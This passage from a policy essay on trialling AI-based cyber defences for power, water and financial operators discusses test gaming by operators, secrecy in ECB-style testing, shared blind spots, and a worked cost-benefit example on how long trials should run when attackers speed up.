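Operators have an incentive to prepare specifically for any test that has consequences. A power company might put its best analysts on duty during the trial or tune its detector to the attacks it expects. Secrecy helps, so the ECB's rules keep a bank's defenders from knowing about the test and allow the authorities to withhold the attestation if the secret gets out. Richter and Wellischowitsch suggest also changing the scenarios, for instance by simulating an attack through a supplier in one test and by a disloyal employee in the next.

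Preparing for a test isn't always bad, however. An operator that tunes its detector to catch 14 very different attacks has become harder to attack, whatever its motive. Preparation is a problem when the test is narrow or predictable, or when the operator can pass with measures that stop working the following week. Retests after updates and monthly reporting of response times would catch much of this, because it is expensive to maintain the appearance of working defences all year.

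Richter and Wellischowitsch warn that if supervisors, banks and testers all settle on the same approach, they will share the same blind spots. They propose outside panels, including people from beyond finance, to challenge the methods. Power and water regulators that copy the financial model would probably copy its blind spots too. They would also have another, because bank testers rarely deal with pumps or turbines.

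### Waiting while attackers speed up

Safeguards take time, and *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its 18 recommendations to the US government include making it easier to use AI defences in operational technology. Security vendors would benefit from that, but the concern is reasonable, because an operator that spends two years on trials may suffer an attack that an imperfect tool would have stopped.

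In the earlier invented example, a well-installed tool was worth €1 million a year and a hastily installed one lost €3 million. A six-month trial therefore costs half a year's benefit, or €0.5 million. A hasty installation that goes badly and isn't noticed for a year leaves the operator €4 million worse off than a good one. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if more than one hasty installation in eight would go badly (0.5 ÷ 4).

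If intrusions became twice as common, the good tool would be worth €4 million a year and the hasty one would lose €2 million. The trial would cost €2 million and save €6 million each time it prevented a bad installation, so it would be worthwhile only if more than one in three hasty installations went badly. Faster attackers strengthen the case for moving quickly, and a regulator would be wrong to ignore this.

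The trade-off is milder in practice because the operator still has defences during a trial. A read-only tool can raise alerts from its first weeks, and the project team would act on genuine ones. Meanwhile, the operator can install patches, separate networks and protect its administrator accounts, none of which depends on the trial. The trial mainly delays giving the tool control over other systems, where a mistake would be hardest to undo. An operator already under attack might reasonably give the tool that control sooner, provided that it tells its regulator and tests the tool afterwards.
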